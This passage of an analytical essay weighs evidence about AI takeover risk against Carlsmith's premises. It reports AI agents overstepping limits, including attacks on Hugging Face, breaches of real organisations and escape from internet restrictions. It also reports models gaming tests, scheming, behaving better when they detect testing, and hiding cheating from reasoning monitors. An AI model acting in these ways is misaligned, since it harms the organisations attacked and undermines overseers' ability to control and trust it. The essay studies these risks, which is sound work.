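The evidence that AI can take over AI research is more mixed. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's own AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though these figures relied on ratings by its own models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

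Several AI agents also acted outside their instructions on real systems:

- The company whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026 was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's incident report.
- The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.
- In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past the limits on its internet access.

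Britain's AI Security Institute studied similar behaviour in a simulation. According to The Next Web, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results count against the hope that more capable models will automatically behave better.

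METR's review of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. They were pursuing a narrow task by forbidden means. This fits Carlsmith's idea that an AI may seek whatever helps with its objective, but it is far from an attempt to gain power over people. The damage was also tiny compared with the trillion dollars in premise 4. People did notice the attack, though OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until a week after it ended.

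Developers' research on deception supports both sides. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that special training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules in tests from 13% to 0.4%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deception is an engineering problem that can be solved by engineering. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which made it behave better, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats such awareness as a precondition of the danger, because an AI must be able to tell training from use in order to behave well only during training.

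Monitoring has a similar weakness. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a second model could catch a lot of cheating by reading that reasoning. But when they punished a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it, which made the cheating harder for the monitor to catch.

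All this supports premise 3 and makes premise 4 somewhat easier to believe. It is also relevant to the hope for a ban, since Cappelen and colleagues thought accidents might persuade people to stop, as the *Hindenburg* fire ended passenger airship travel. The accidents of 2026 led to pauses of weeks and a voluntary agreement at the White House, which is much less than a ban, but the accidents were also small.

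This evidence has little bearing on premises 5 and 6. An agent that breaks into a company shows that it will violate limits its developers set, but not that many such agents could defeat governments and armies and permanently subjugate humanity, still less that they would kill everyone. People regained control in 2026, but that is only weak evidence against the argument, which is about far more capable systems.

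Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why direct evidence for this last step is hard to get. If a person can describe in detail how AI might kill everyone, then thinking of it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, which was supposed to be what made AI special. A convincing description would also lead people to prevent what it described, and anyone who had worked out such a plan would be wise to keep it secret. Nielsen contrasts this with the physicists who warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, who could say which materials would split and why.

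These are good reasons not to expect a detailed proof, but they don't make up for the lack of one, because someone could say the same about a danger that doesn't exist.

### Where psychology could distort each premise

Psychology is of little help in assessing premise 1. An executive may exaggerate what his models can do to impress investors, but outsiders can give the models a task and see whether they finish it.

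Critics say that people at AI companies want money and status. If they are right, their claim is some evidence for Carlsmith's premise 2, that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI.

Motives can more easily bias judgments about premise 3. Engineers tend to overrate their own solutions, and a safety researcher whose job exists because the problem is hard may be slow to notice that it is getting easier. Both can interpret the fall from 13% to 0.4% the way they hoped to. But they can also agree on a new test and find out within a few months who was right, so the bias needn't last.

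Premise 4 requires people to extrapolate from known incidents to a disaster thousands of times larger. They could overestimate its likelihood because a dramatic break-in is easier to remember than the millions of times an agent did as it was told. They could also underestimate it because every incident they have seen so far ended harmlessly. Over the years, accident reports and insurance claims will at least show whether the damage is growing.

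By premise 5 there is almost nothing to observe. No machine has ever taken power from a country, so people have to imagine how the struggle would go, and they are likely to rely on whatever comes to mind. Some think of a film or a well-written scenario, where each added detail makes the defeat more convincing even though it makes the whole story less probable. Others think of the fact that humans have always prevailed. Nielsen thinks many of these differences come from training rather than from what people want to believe. He suggests that physicists and chemists know how much destructive power can be hidden in ordinary matter, while economists have a better sense of scarcity and of what slows things down.

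Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI are friends and colleagues who are "*heavily* selected" for being worried, and that this probably affects his judgement in ways unrelated to the truth. He tried to allow for this in all his figures. That would have been easiest for the first, where he can observe what AI does, and hardest for the fifth, where he relies mostly on his own intuition and that of his friends and colleagues.

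Premise 6 is partly a question of values, so judgments about it could be affected by the prejudice Hanson describes. Someone who finds machines repellent may be too quick to call a future run by them worthless. Carlsmith gave this premise 95% and admits that he hadn't thought about it very much. Raising it to 100% would add only a quarter of a percentage point to his total, but the total could fall a long way if 95% is much too high because the machines might create something good.

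Extinction requires one more step, from humans without power to no humans at all, and speculation about this step is the least constrained. Cappelen and colleagues mention futures in which AI keeps people in a sort of wildlife refuge, or leaves them a planet that suits humans but not machines. Both these futures and extinction sound like science fiction, and nobody can test which outcome machines would prefer.

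A reader who distrusts her intuition about premise 5 still can't assign the premise a probability of zero, because doubting the source of a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, a probability of 1% for premise 5 gives a total risk of about 0.1%, and 90% gives about 12%.
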